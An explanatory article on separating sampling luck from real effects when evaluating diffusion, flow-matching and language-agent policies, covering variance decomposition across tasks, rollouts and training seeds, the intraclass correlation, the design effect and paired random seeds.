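# Telling sampling luck from real effects when evaluating diffusion policies, flow-matching policies and language agents

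## What varies when the same policy is run twice

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran a trained robot policy on ten fixed ball placements, and it succeeded on seven. Six days later, the same weights succeeded on only two of the same ten placements.

A policy is the part of a system that maps observations to actions. For a robot arm, the observations are camera images and joint angles, and the actions are joint targets. A language agent is a language model that works through tools such as a command line. Its observations are text and tool output, and its actions are messages and commands. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time limit. A rollout's start is its initial condition, such as the position of a ball or the state of a code repository. A checkpoint is one fixed set of trained weights.

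Researchers usually evaluate a checkpoint by the share of its rollouts that succeed, and compare a new method with an older one by comparing their shares. Cowling's checkpoint changed by five successes between sets of ten rollouts with no change of method, so two equally good methods could differ by that much on ten rollouts each. To tell such a gap from a real improvement, researchers need to know where the randomness comes from.

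### How each kind of policy draws its actions

Diffusion models are best known as image generators, which turn random noise into a picture through many small corrections. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, applied the same procedure to robot actions. At each decision the policy draws a block of random numbers $A^K$ from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, one number for every coordinate of every action in a short sequence. A neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$ takes the current observation $O$ and this noisy sequence and estimates the noise. The policy subtracts part of the estimate and repeats the step $K$ times:

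$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are scaling constants, and the last term is fresh Gaussian noise. The final $A^0$ is the action sequence. The robot executes part of it, takes a new observation, and repeats the process from a new random block.

Chance affects a rollout through both the initial draw and the noise added along the way. In a test where a robot had to push a T-shaped block, it could pass the block on the left or the right. Chi and colleagues found that the policy had learned both routes and kept to one within each rollout. Two rollouts from the same start can therefore differ in their whole route as well as in small movements.

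Many deployed versions leave out the added noise by using DDIM (Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models), a faster sampler that removes noise by a fixed rule. Chi and colleagues used 100 denoising steps in training and 10 on the robot. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) point out in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* that with DDIM, the initial draw is the only randomness left in the policy. Their method replaces that draw with a constant vector.

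Flow matching is a close relative. In training, the network receives demonstrated actions mixed with Gaussian noise in varying proportions and learns a velocity field, that is, a direction and speed that lead from any such mixture towards the demonstrated actions. To act, the policy draws a random vector and follows the field from time $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$, which amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation. *π0* (2024), which introduced a robot model of this kind, used ten steps to produce a chunk of 50 actions:

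$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^\tau + 0.1\,v_\theta(A^\tau, o), \qquad A^0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The sampling steps are deterministic, but the output is still random because the starting vector is random. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that contain a pretrained vision and language model. According to *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), their success rate therefore depends on how one samples the initial noise. The paper measures its checkpoints under two noise distributions and reports both results.

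Flow-matching policies differ in how much randomness they use. Reinforcement learning needs a probability for each action, which deterministic integration of the flow equation does not supply. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026) therefore trains with a stochastic version of the equation that adds noise at every step.

A policy that makes only one random draw per decision still makes many draws over a rollout. Cowling's robot took up to 30 commands a second for up to 30 seconds. Over that time, a π0.5 policy (a successor to π0) that executes 50 actions per chunk makes as many as 18 draws, and Diffusion Policy, which executes 24 actions per chunk, makes as many as 38.

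Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, used a deterministic simulator to isolate the effect of the policy's random draws. They ran π0.5 three times from each start, and 39% to 60% of starts, depending on the task, produced both successes and failures. On one of the tasks they also fixed the policy's random numbers, and all three repeats then had the same outcome from each of the 100 starts.

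A language agent makes a random choice for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next pick. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and setting it to 0 makes the software always pick the most probable token.

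In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe a rollout of such an agent as a growing chain: the prompt, the model's response, the tool's reply, the next response, and so on, with each step depending on everything before it. They ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. For one open-weight model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs of the same task first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. The lower temperature delays the split but doesn't prevent it, because the arithmetic on the servers is not perfectly repeatable.

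### Why small differences grow

A policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next observation and that observation changes the next action. An early difference between two runs therefore affects later steps and does not average out as independent errors would.

Bjarnason and colleagues trace two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, on the task of adding a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94 the wording of the model's reasoning differed slightly, and the first tool calls then differed too. One run searched inside a single file whose path it had assumed, and it ended up patching the wrong place and failing. The other searched the whole directory, which led it to the correct location, and it succeeded.

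The theory of compounding error in robot control is suggestive here but does not quite fit, because it concerns the gap between a learned policy and the expert it imitates, not the gap between two runs of one policy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some control problems the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Earlier theory shows that with discrete tokens the error grows at most polynomially. The exponential result also describes hard cases. In the same paper's simulations, a diffusion policy suffered less from compounding error than plain imitation did, and executing actions in chunks helped further.

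Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, disturbs a single action and tracks how far the run drifts from an undisturbed one, across twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Where the policy replans at every step, both runs receive the same random numbers, so the drift comes from the disturbance alone.

The gap between runs grows quickly at first, then levels off. On a simple lifting task, while the robot executed a chunk of actions without new observations, the median growth rate over eight steps was 0.090 per step, enough to double a deviation in about eight actions. In demonstrations of the same task, 70% of states showed clear growth over eight steps, but only 21% did over 24. Letting the policy replan from new observations rarely shrank the gap.

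Two runs of a robot policy separate early and tend to stay separated, though the gap does not generally grow without limit. This separation is enough to change the outcome wherever success depends on a narrow margin. In one run, for example, the gripper may close slightly to one side of a ball and knock it away, and the two runs then face different scenes. Such margins matter a good deal in practice. Of the 1,340 rollouts that Cowling scored, 259 failed because the gripper closed without ever having the ball between its jaws, and another 161 failed because it had the ball and lost it.

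### The sources of randomness in a score

The policy's own draws (its sampling noise) are one source among several. From the broadest to the last, they are:

- The choice of tasks. A benchmark holds a finite list, and another equally sensible list would give another score.
- The starts. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents that control robots, found that layouts of one task differ noticeably in difficulty. It fixed the layouts in advance and gave four of them to each of the 23 tasks, out of 42, where a single rollout was least reliable. People can bias this choice as well. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes a "sweet-spot effect", in which testers who adapt to a policy come to favour object positions where it works.
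- The training seed, the number that sets the initial weights, the order of the data and the noise in training. Each seed gives a different checkpoint. Four seeds of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, learned from the same 50 demonstrations in Cowling's study and scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10, a wider spread than chance in ten rollouts readily explains.
- Sampling noise, as described above.
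- The environment and the hardware. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark on low-cost robot arms, lists incorrect scene resets, changing daylight, worn objects and a misaligned camera. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that fell from 13 successes in 20 to none in 8 on identical starts after an unrelated change to the lab. For a language agent the equivalents are tools that time out or reply differently.
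- Grading. Cowling checked the operator's score sheet against the recordings and found 27 errors in 1,340 rollouts, which lowered the count of successes from 473 to 463. An operator's decision about when to stop a hopeless attempt can also move a score.

Simulation removes some environmental noise, but not always all of it. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that an audit in a companion study found pairs of rollouts with the same seed and robot state but different first camera images. The audit did not isolate the cause. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated 50 policies three times each with the same scene and rollout seeds, and the median policy's highest and lowest success rates still differed by 1.39 percentage points.

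Controlling one source of variation does not remove the others. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, sensibly reuses the same starting layouts for every model so that none benefits from lucky starts, but this does not remove sampling noise. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) kept the simulated scenes identical, let only the action noise of the robot model GR00T N1.5 vary, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The average success rate still fluctuated. It is also unclear how much of Cowling's drop from seven to two came from the policy's random draws, because other things in the real room could have changed over the six days.

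### Error bars for three different questions

The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of rollouts. Cowling's Diffusion Policy, trained on 25 demonstrations, succeeded in 6 of 20, or 30%. That figure estimates an unknown quantity: the share the policy would reach over endlessly many rollouts. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth. For $n$ independent rollouts and an observed rate $\hat{p}$ it is

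$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20}} \approx 0.10,$$

or about ten percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 10% to 50%. Cowling uses the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, and gets 15% to 52%.

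Comparisons between policies are less certain, because both success rates contribute error. Suppose a rival policy succeeded in 10 of 20 separate rollouts. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 15 points. The interval for the rival's 20-point lead then runs from roughly −10 to +50, which is too wide to tell which policy is better.

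Everything above assumes that the rollouts are independent and have the same chance of success. Whether that assumption is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

If the question is only whether this checkpoint is better on this task list, every repeat uses the same tasks and starting conditions, so differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty. For example, a policy that always succeeds on three of ten placements and always fails on the other seven scores 30% every time, so its standard error for this question is zero.

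When the question is whether the checkpoint is better on tasks of this kind, the same ten placements become a sample, and another ten might have included five easy ones. The imaginary policy now has a standard error of about 14 points, which a thousand more rollouts on the old placements would not reduce. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) gives the general result that, as the number of attempts per configuration grows, the variance of the benchmark score (its squared standard error) falls only to $\sigma^2/K$, where $K$ is the number of sampled configurations and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true success rate across configurations. Reducing it further requires sampling more configurations.

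The distinction also applies to language models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, shows separate estimates for each.

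A claim that a training recipe is better needs a third kind of error bar, because the recipe would produce a different checkpoint with another training seed. Cowling's 6 of 20 came from two checkpoints with ten rollouts each, so the sample size for judging the recipe is two. Papers often have only one checkpoint per recipe. *Mulligan* notes that each policy in its real-robot plots comes from a single training run and that the error bars therefore leave out variation between runs.

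*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports the two kinds of spread separately, with a standard deviation across three training seeds and confidence intervals for the rollouts. It uses 1,500 rollouts for each group of tasks, 500 per seed. At a success rate of 90%, the formula above would give a standard error of less than one percentage point. That standard error applies only to the three trained checkpoints, and a policy trained with a fourth seed could still score several points higher or lower.

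## How the variance of a score divides among tasks, training runs and rollouts

The choice of tasks and the policy's sampling noise both contribute to the variance of a score. Researchers who know the size of each contribution can decide whether to spend a budget on new tasks or on repeats of the same ones. Differences between training runs add a third contribution, which neither new tasks nor repeats reduce. Below, "task" can also mean a start within one task, such as one of Cowling's ball placements.

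### The variance of a single rollout

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy succeeds on task $i$, and let $\mu$ be the average of these probabilities over all tasks of the relevant kind. Write $Y = 1$ for a success and $Y = 0$ for a failure. Because $Y^2 = Y$, the variance of one rollout on a randomly chosen task is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[Y^2] - E[Y]^2 = \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

Adding and subtracting $E[p^2]$, the average squared probability, splits this into two parts:

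$$\mu(1-\mu) = \underbrace{\left(E[p^2] - \mu^2\right)}_{\mathrm{Var}(p)} + \underbrace{\left(\mu - E[p^2]\right)}_{E[p(1-p)]}$$

This is the law of total variance, applied to a yes-or-no outcome. The between-task variance, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ or $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much the true success probability varies from task to task. The within-task variance, $E[p(1-p)]$ or $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much repeated rollouts of the same task vary, averaged over tasks.

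The total variance depends only on the average success rate. For example, suppose two policies both average 50%. The first always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its between-task variance is 0.25 and its within-task variance is zero. The second has an even chance on every task, so its between-task variance is zero and its within-task variance is 0.25. Their scores on a fresh list of tasks are equally uncertain, but if both run through the same list again, the first policy will repeat its score exactly, while the second policy's score can change.

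Sampling settings can shift variance between tasks and rollouts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At temperature 0.2, most of the noise in the differences between models came from the choice of questions, while at 0.8 most came from the models' sampling. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

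Rerunning a fixed task list does not change any $p_i$, so the scores have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ for $n$ tasks, which does not include the between-task variance. In an example from Wang, two deterministic models get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Every rerun gives the same two scores, but on a fresh set of 100 questions each score has a standard deviation of about five, so the order could easily reverse.

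### Whether to add tasks or rollouts

Suppose the evaluator draws $n$ tasks and runs $T$ rollouts on each. The average for one task has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/T$, because repeats average out the policy's luck but not the difficulty of the task. Averaging over $n$ independent tasks divides everything by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/T}{n}$$

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the within-task and between-task variance for 16 language models, each of which attempted 99 recent programming problems five times. The within-task part, $\sigma_w^2$, is the average over problems of $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) \times T/(T-1)$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate on a problem, $T$ is the number of runs per problem, and the factor $T/(T-1)$ corrects for the small number of runs. A problem with three successes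 in five contributes $0.24 \times 5/4 = 0.30$. The between-task part is the variance of $\hat{p}$ across problems minus $\sigma_w^2/T$. The method needs at least two runs per problem.

Repeating each problem endlessly would lower the variance of a score from $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/n$ to $\sigma_b^2/n$. This reduces the variance by a factor of 1.34 for the median model and 1.71 for the model that gains most, which narrows their confidence intervals by 14% and 23%. The gain is small because the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.3, and they caution that the maximum gain could be larger at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, which are common in work on repeated attempts.

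For physical robots, the choice of scenes can matter even more. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* tested two robots, Spot and Stretch, on randomly generated shelf layouts. Spot opened 88% of drawers on average and Stretch opened 64%. But Spot's rate was 65% in one subset of layouts and 100% in another, and Stretch reached 71% in its best subset, above Spot's worst.

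The best number of repeats depends on costs. Let $c_t$ be the cost of adding a task (writing and checking it, or building the scene) and $c_r$ the cost of one rollout. A budget $B$ then pays for $n = B/(c_t + Tc_r)$ tasks, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}\right)(c_t + Tc_r).$$

Multiplied out, the expression has one term that grows with $T$, namely $\sigma_b^2 c_r T$, and one that shrinks, $\sigma_w^2 c_t/T$. The remaining terms do not depend on $T$. The minimum lies where the growing and the shrinking term are equal:

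$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

*The Implementation Lottery* (2026), which divides a budget between writing new programs and rerunning existing ones, identifies this as Cochran's (1977) standard rule for two-stage sampling. If the two variances are equal and a new scene uses as much of the budget as nine rollouts, the evaluator should run three rollouts per scene.

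When a new task requires nothing beyond its rollout, the formula gives fewer than one rollout per task, so the best plan is one rollout on each of as many tasks as possible. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves this as a lemma. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 rollouts and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, where running four rollouts on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than running 40 on each of ten.

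However, adding a task usually takes resources. With the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured, repeats become worthwhile once a new task takes the equivalent of more than about 3.5 model runs, and five repeats are optimal when it takes the equivalent of 88. The exact number of repeats matters little. If a new task took ten times as much as that, using five repeats would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the optimum, and if it took a tenth as much, 9% wider.

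This is reassuring because the variances in the formula are themselves estimates. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work by Urbano and colleagues, who documented how much the predictions of such planning studies depend on the sample used. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem, and their main reason for repeating runs is to estimate the two variances.

### When the task list cannot grow

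Most people who use a benchmark cannot add tasks to it, so they can choose only $T$. For a claim about only these tasks, the variance is $\sigma_w^2/(nT)$, which falls towards zero as $T$ grows. For a claim about tasks of this kind in general, the variance cannot fall below $\sigma_b^2/n$, the floor described earlier, however large $T$ is.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes a planning exercise on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences among questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the best plan used its calls on new questions first. When the questions ran out, it went on to vary the wording of the prompt. A strategy that asked each question only once could use no more calls at that point, and its error stopped falling.

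Some robot benchmarks specify what their error bars cover. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for dexterous hands, runs 100 rollouts per task and computes a standard error that is explicitly conditional on the tasks and policies it tested. This error bar is probably somewhat too wide for an exact rerun, because the 100 rollouts mix different layouts, lighting and camera positions in set proportions, and the formula counts the differences in difficulty among these conditions as luck.

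A common shortcut treats all $nT$ rollouts as though each came from a separate task and applies the simple standard-error formula, or a refinement of it, with $nT$ as the sample size. The result is not valid for either claim. The table gives the full widths of the 95% intervals, in percentage points, for three of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

| Model | Success rate | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Pooled interval | Interval for new problems | Interval for the same 99 problems |
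|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.188 | 0.055 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.090 | 0.064 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.218 | 0.011 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the old ones. In simulations matched to three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the average over all such problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

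### Intraclass correlation

The reason pooling fails is that two rollouts of the same task tend to end alike. The intraclass correlation measures how strongly:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between two rollouts of the same task. The rollouts share only the probability $p_i$, so their covariance across tasks is $\mathrm{Var}(p) = \sigma_b^2$, and dividing this by the variance of a single rollout gives $\rho$. At $\rho = 1$ a second rollout always has the same outcome as the first, and at $\rho = 0$ it is as informative as a rollout of a new task.

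Dividing the correct variance of a score by the pooled one gives a simple correction, the design effect:

$$\frac{(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/T)/n}{(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/(nT)} = 1 + (T-1)\rho$$

For claims about new tasks, pooled intervals are too narrow by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which is 1 + (repeats per task − 1) × the intraclass correlation. Adding repeats can therefore make the error bar more misleading. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question. At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, near the middle of the values they found, a pooled interval would be 5.7 times too narrow. Their paper gives the pooled formula as its standard error, but this disagrees with the correct variance it gives later, which has separate terms for tasks and repeats.

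The intraclass correlation $\rho$ depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.1 on half the tasks and 0.9 on the other half, $\rho$ is 0.64. If it succeeds half the time on every task, $\rho$ is zero. Enough repeats would establish a real gain in accuracy on either set of tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues also propose $\rho$ as a measure of an agent's reliability, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if $\rho$ rises too, which is too strict. They acknowledge that a low value need not mean a bad benchmark, since some tasks call for exploration.

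### The part that comes from training

All rollouts of a checkpoint share whatever luck it had in training. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of the true success rate across training seeds, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance of rollouts from a given checkpoint. For $S$ seeds with $m$ rollouts each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Sm}.$$

More rollouts per checkpoint shrink only the rollout term. The seed term falls only if the researchers train more checkpoints.

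In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured the terms in a fuller version of this formula for small agents in a simulated grid world, training one type of network with 30 seeds and testing each checkpoint repeatedly on the same 64 maps. The agent's sampling contributed 0.131 to the variance per rollout, the maps 0.091, particular seeds doing better on particular maps 0.018, and the training seed on its own only 0.003.

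Averaging a score over 64 maps reduces the sampling part of the variance to 0.0021 and the part specific to seed and map to 0.0003. It does not reduce the 0.0032 from the seed, which looks negligible in that list but becomes the largest of the three. The difficulty of the maps is the same for every seed, so it drops out. Scores of single checkpoints therefore differ with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points, which unlimited retesting would lower only to 5.9.

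The same arithmetic applies to robot benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) retrained agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, and found average seed variances between 0.001 and 0.006. The top row shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for three seeds with 500 rollouts each, as in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*. It assumes an average success rate of 80% and a seed variance of 0.0036, which means the true success rate has a standard deviation of six percentage points across seeds.

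| Training seeds | Rollouts per seed | Standard error from pooling all rollouts | Standard error including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The pooled 95% interval in the top row is about 80% ± 2 points, but it would contain the training recipe's true score only about 42% of the time. Ten times as many rollouts would barely improve the estimate but would shrink the pooled interval to a third of its width. Spreading the original 1,500 rollouts over 15 seeds would nearly halve the real error. Rollouts of the same checkpoint have an intraclass correlation of only about 0.02 here, but with 500 rollouts per checkpoint, that is enough to make the pooled interval 3.5 times too narrow.

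In practice the interval is wider, because the evaluator has to estimate $\sigma_s^2$ from the same few seeds. The usual multiplier of 1.96 then rises to 2.8 with five seeds, 4.3 with three and 12.7 with two. For the top row, the interval would be roughly ± 16 points. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the half-width of the interval, averaged over tasks, fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

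Counting rollouts as if they were training runs is a form of pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from a single network simulation: "You have one experimental unit, observed a million times." The remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number and compute the statistics from those numbers. *PAVE* (2026), a robot-learning paper, does this in one set of experiments, reporting a sample size of three for three training seeds with 100 trials each.

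On Cowling's robot arm, four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten rollouts each. Pooling the rollouts gives 15 successes in 40, or 37.5%, with an interval of about ± 15 points. Treating the four seeds as the sample widens the interval to ± 40 points, which is too wide to give more than a little information about the training recipe.

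How much the seed matters also varies between policies. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) found that SmolVLA seeds on a low-cost arm differed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.04), mostly in how often the arm began to move. With 200 demonstrations, the arm began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts for the four seeds, even though their prediction errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%. For ACT, a policy trained from scratch, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance could explain.

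Training luck can also make some checkpoints fail completely while others succeed, in which case an average score describes few of them. Beigi and Conneely (2026), in *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model*, trained small networks to bow a simulated violin. On one string, 8 of the 20 seeds of one design got stuck after a sudden change of bow speed and produced almost no proper tone for the rest of the stroke. Testing a stuck checkpoint on more strokes would only have measured its failure more precisely.

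### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores and ratings, extends the decomposition from the score of one system to whether a test can rank several systems. It treats each outcome as the sum of an overall mean and four contributions: how good the system is, how hard the task is, how well the system suits the task (the system-by-task interaction), and rollout noise.

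If every system attempts the same tasks, a task that is equally hard for all of them leaves the ranking unchanged, so task difficulty drops out. The interaction does not. The reliability of a ranking over $n$ shared tasks with $T$ rollouts each is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{system}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{system}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{interaction}}^2/n + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/(nT)}.$$

Suppose the true success rates of the systems have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.01), the interaction variance is 0.03, and the noise variance is 0.10. One rollout on each of 50 tasks gives a reliability of 0.79. Four rollouts on each task raise it to 0.90, and running the 200 rollouts on 200 different tasks instead gives 0.94. If the standard deviation among systems is only 2 points, one rollout on each of the same 50 tasks gives 0.13. Reliability in this sense therefore depends on which systems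 are compared. The intraclass correlation of the previous pages instead measures how well repeated rollouts distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

The formula for comparing robots in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* omits the interaction between robot and layout. It assumes that each layout is equally difficult for both robots, so that difficulty cancels completely when they share layouts. That is a strong assumption for robots that differ in reach and in how they move, and the true error is probably larger than the formula gives.

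Language agents' scores also depend on how well the model suits its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for this interaction and divides it by the number of scaffolds, so adding tasks does not reduce it. In the paper's data, rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold) were reliable, but rankings of the underlying models were much less so. Infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

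Hardy and colleagues had repeated rollouts for few of the combinations of model, scaffold and task in their data. They therefore cannot tell whether a model and scaffold really suit a particular task or scored well on it by luck, so they treat both effects as one residual term.

### A worked example

One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 software-repair tasks, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. These figures are enough to roughly decompose the variance.

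The total variance of a single rollout is $0.344 \times 0.656 \approx 0.226$. Because the task list was the same each time, the variance of the ten scores estimates $\sigma_w^2/500$. The within-task variance is therefore about

$$500 \times 0.015^2 \approx 0.11,$$

which leaves about 0.11 between tasks. Roughly half the variance of a single rollout is sampling, and the intraclass correlation is about 0.5. Wang describes success probabilities on language-model benchmarks with a theoretical curve that implies the same even split.

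However, this estimate is very rough because it comes from only ten runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 1.0 to 2.7 points. The within-task variance could then be as low as 0.05 or high enough to account for the entire 0.226, so the share of that total due to sampling is between a quarter and all of it.

Outcomes on individual tasks give a much better estimate of within-task variance than total scores do, because the repeats on each task provide a separate estimate. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, with each outcome decided by a coin flip. The estimate from the five total scores was about 500 times as variable as the one calculated question by question.

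Two further figures for the same agent contain some of this detail. On average over tasks, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) was 52.9%, and the probability that all five succeed (pass^5) was 15.5%. The difference, 37.4%, is the probability of a mixed result. For a task with success probability $p$, and with $q = p(1-p)$, that probability is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5 = 5q(1-q).$$

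The average of $q(1-q)$ is therefore about 0.075. Since $q$ is never more than 0.25, the factor $1-q$ is between 0.75 and 1, so the average of $q$, which is the within-task variance, is between 0.075 and 0.100, or 33% to 44% of the total. Within-task variance of that size would produce a standard deviation between runs of 1.2 to 1.4 points. The observed 1.5 is well within the range expected by chance, though a disturbance that affected a whole run, such as an overloaded server, could also have raised it.

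An older result errs in the other direction, with a spread between runs that understates the noise. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of a GPT-4 agent on 300 tasks, with an average of 17.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. The probability of at least one success in two attempts was 23.9%. Subtracting the single-attempt rate from this gives the average of $p(1-p)$, because $1-(1-p)^2-p = p(1-p)$. The result is 0.06, which implies a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 points, almost three times the reported figure. Six independent runs would agree as closely as these did only about once in fifty experiments.

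For the agent that scored 34.4%, the uncertainty in the split hardly affects the decision about whether to do more runs. A single run estimates the agent's performance on these 500 tasks with a standard error of about 1.5 points, and averaging ten runs reduces that to about 0.5. The standard error is 2.1 points when one run is used to estimate performance on software-repair tasks of this kind, and ten runs reduce it only to 1.6 or 1.7.

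## What fixing and pairing random seeds can do

Programs usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Evaluators use this for three purposes:

- Repeating a result exactly. Someone who reruns a checkpoint with the same seed should get the same actions and the same score, which helps in finding bugs and checking published numbers.
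- Giving two conditions the same starts. The seed sets where the simulator puts the objects, so both policies face the same list of placements.
- Giving two conditions the same sampling noise. The seed sets the random vectors or token draws from which each policy chooses its actions.

A single seed often controls several of these sources of randomness at once. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of open robot models, each run's seed sets the simulator's reset, the order of tasks and the policy's sampling. But the starting configurations come from fixed files, so the 6,000 rollouts from its three seeds on the standard tasks repeat the same configurations. The paper rightly warns against reading the spread among the three scores as a confidence interval for other configurations.

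A training seed can also control different things in different policies. In Cowling's robot-arm study, the seed sets the initial weights of a policy trained from scratch, so every such model with seed 0 starts from the same weights, however many demonstrations it learns from. For the two pretrained policies, the seed affects only the data order and the noise.

### Why pairing makes a difference more precise

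Let $A$ and $B$ be the outcomes of a rollout under two conditions, with averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = E\left[\big((A-\mu_A)-(B-\mu_B)\big)^2\right].$$

Multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive when the two conditions tend to succeed and fail together. If they run on separate tasks with separate random numbers, it is zero, and the two variances add. Exposing both conditions to the same luck raises the covariance, which makes the estimated difference more precise without changing its expected value. This technique is called common random numbers, and Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, traces it to Kahn and Marshall in 1953.

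Shared tasks and shared sampling noise contribute separately. If $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ are the two success probabilities on task $i$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_i(p_{A,i},\,p_{B,i})}_{\text{shared tasks}} + \underbrace{E_i\left[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid i)\right]}_{\text{shared sampling noise}}.$$

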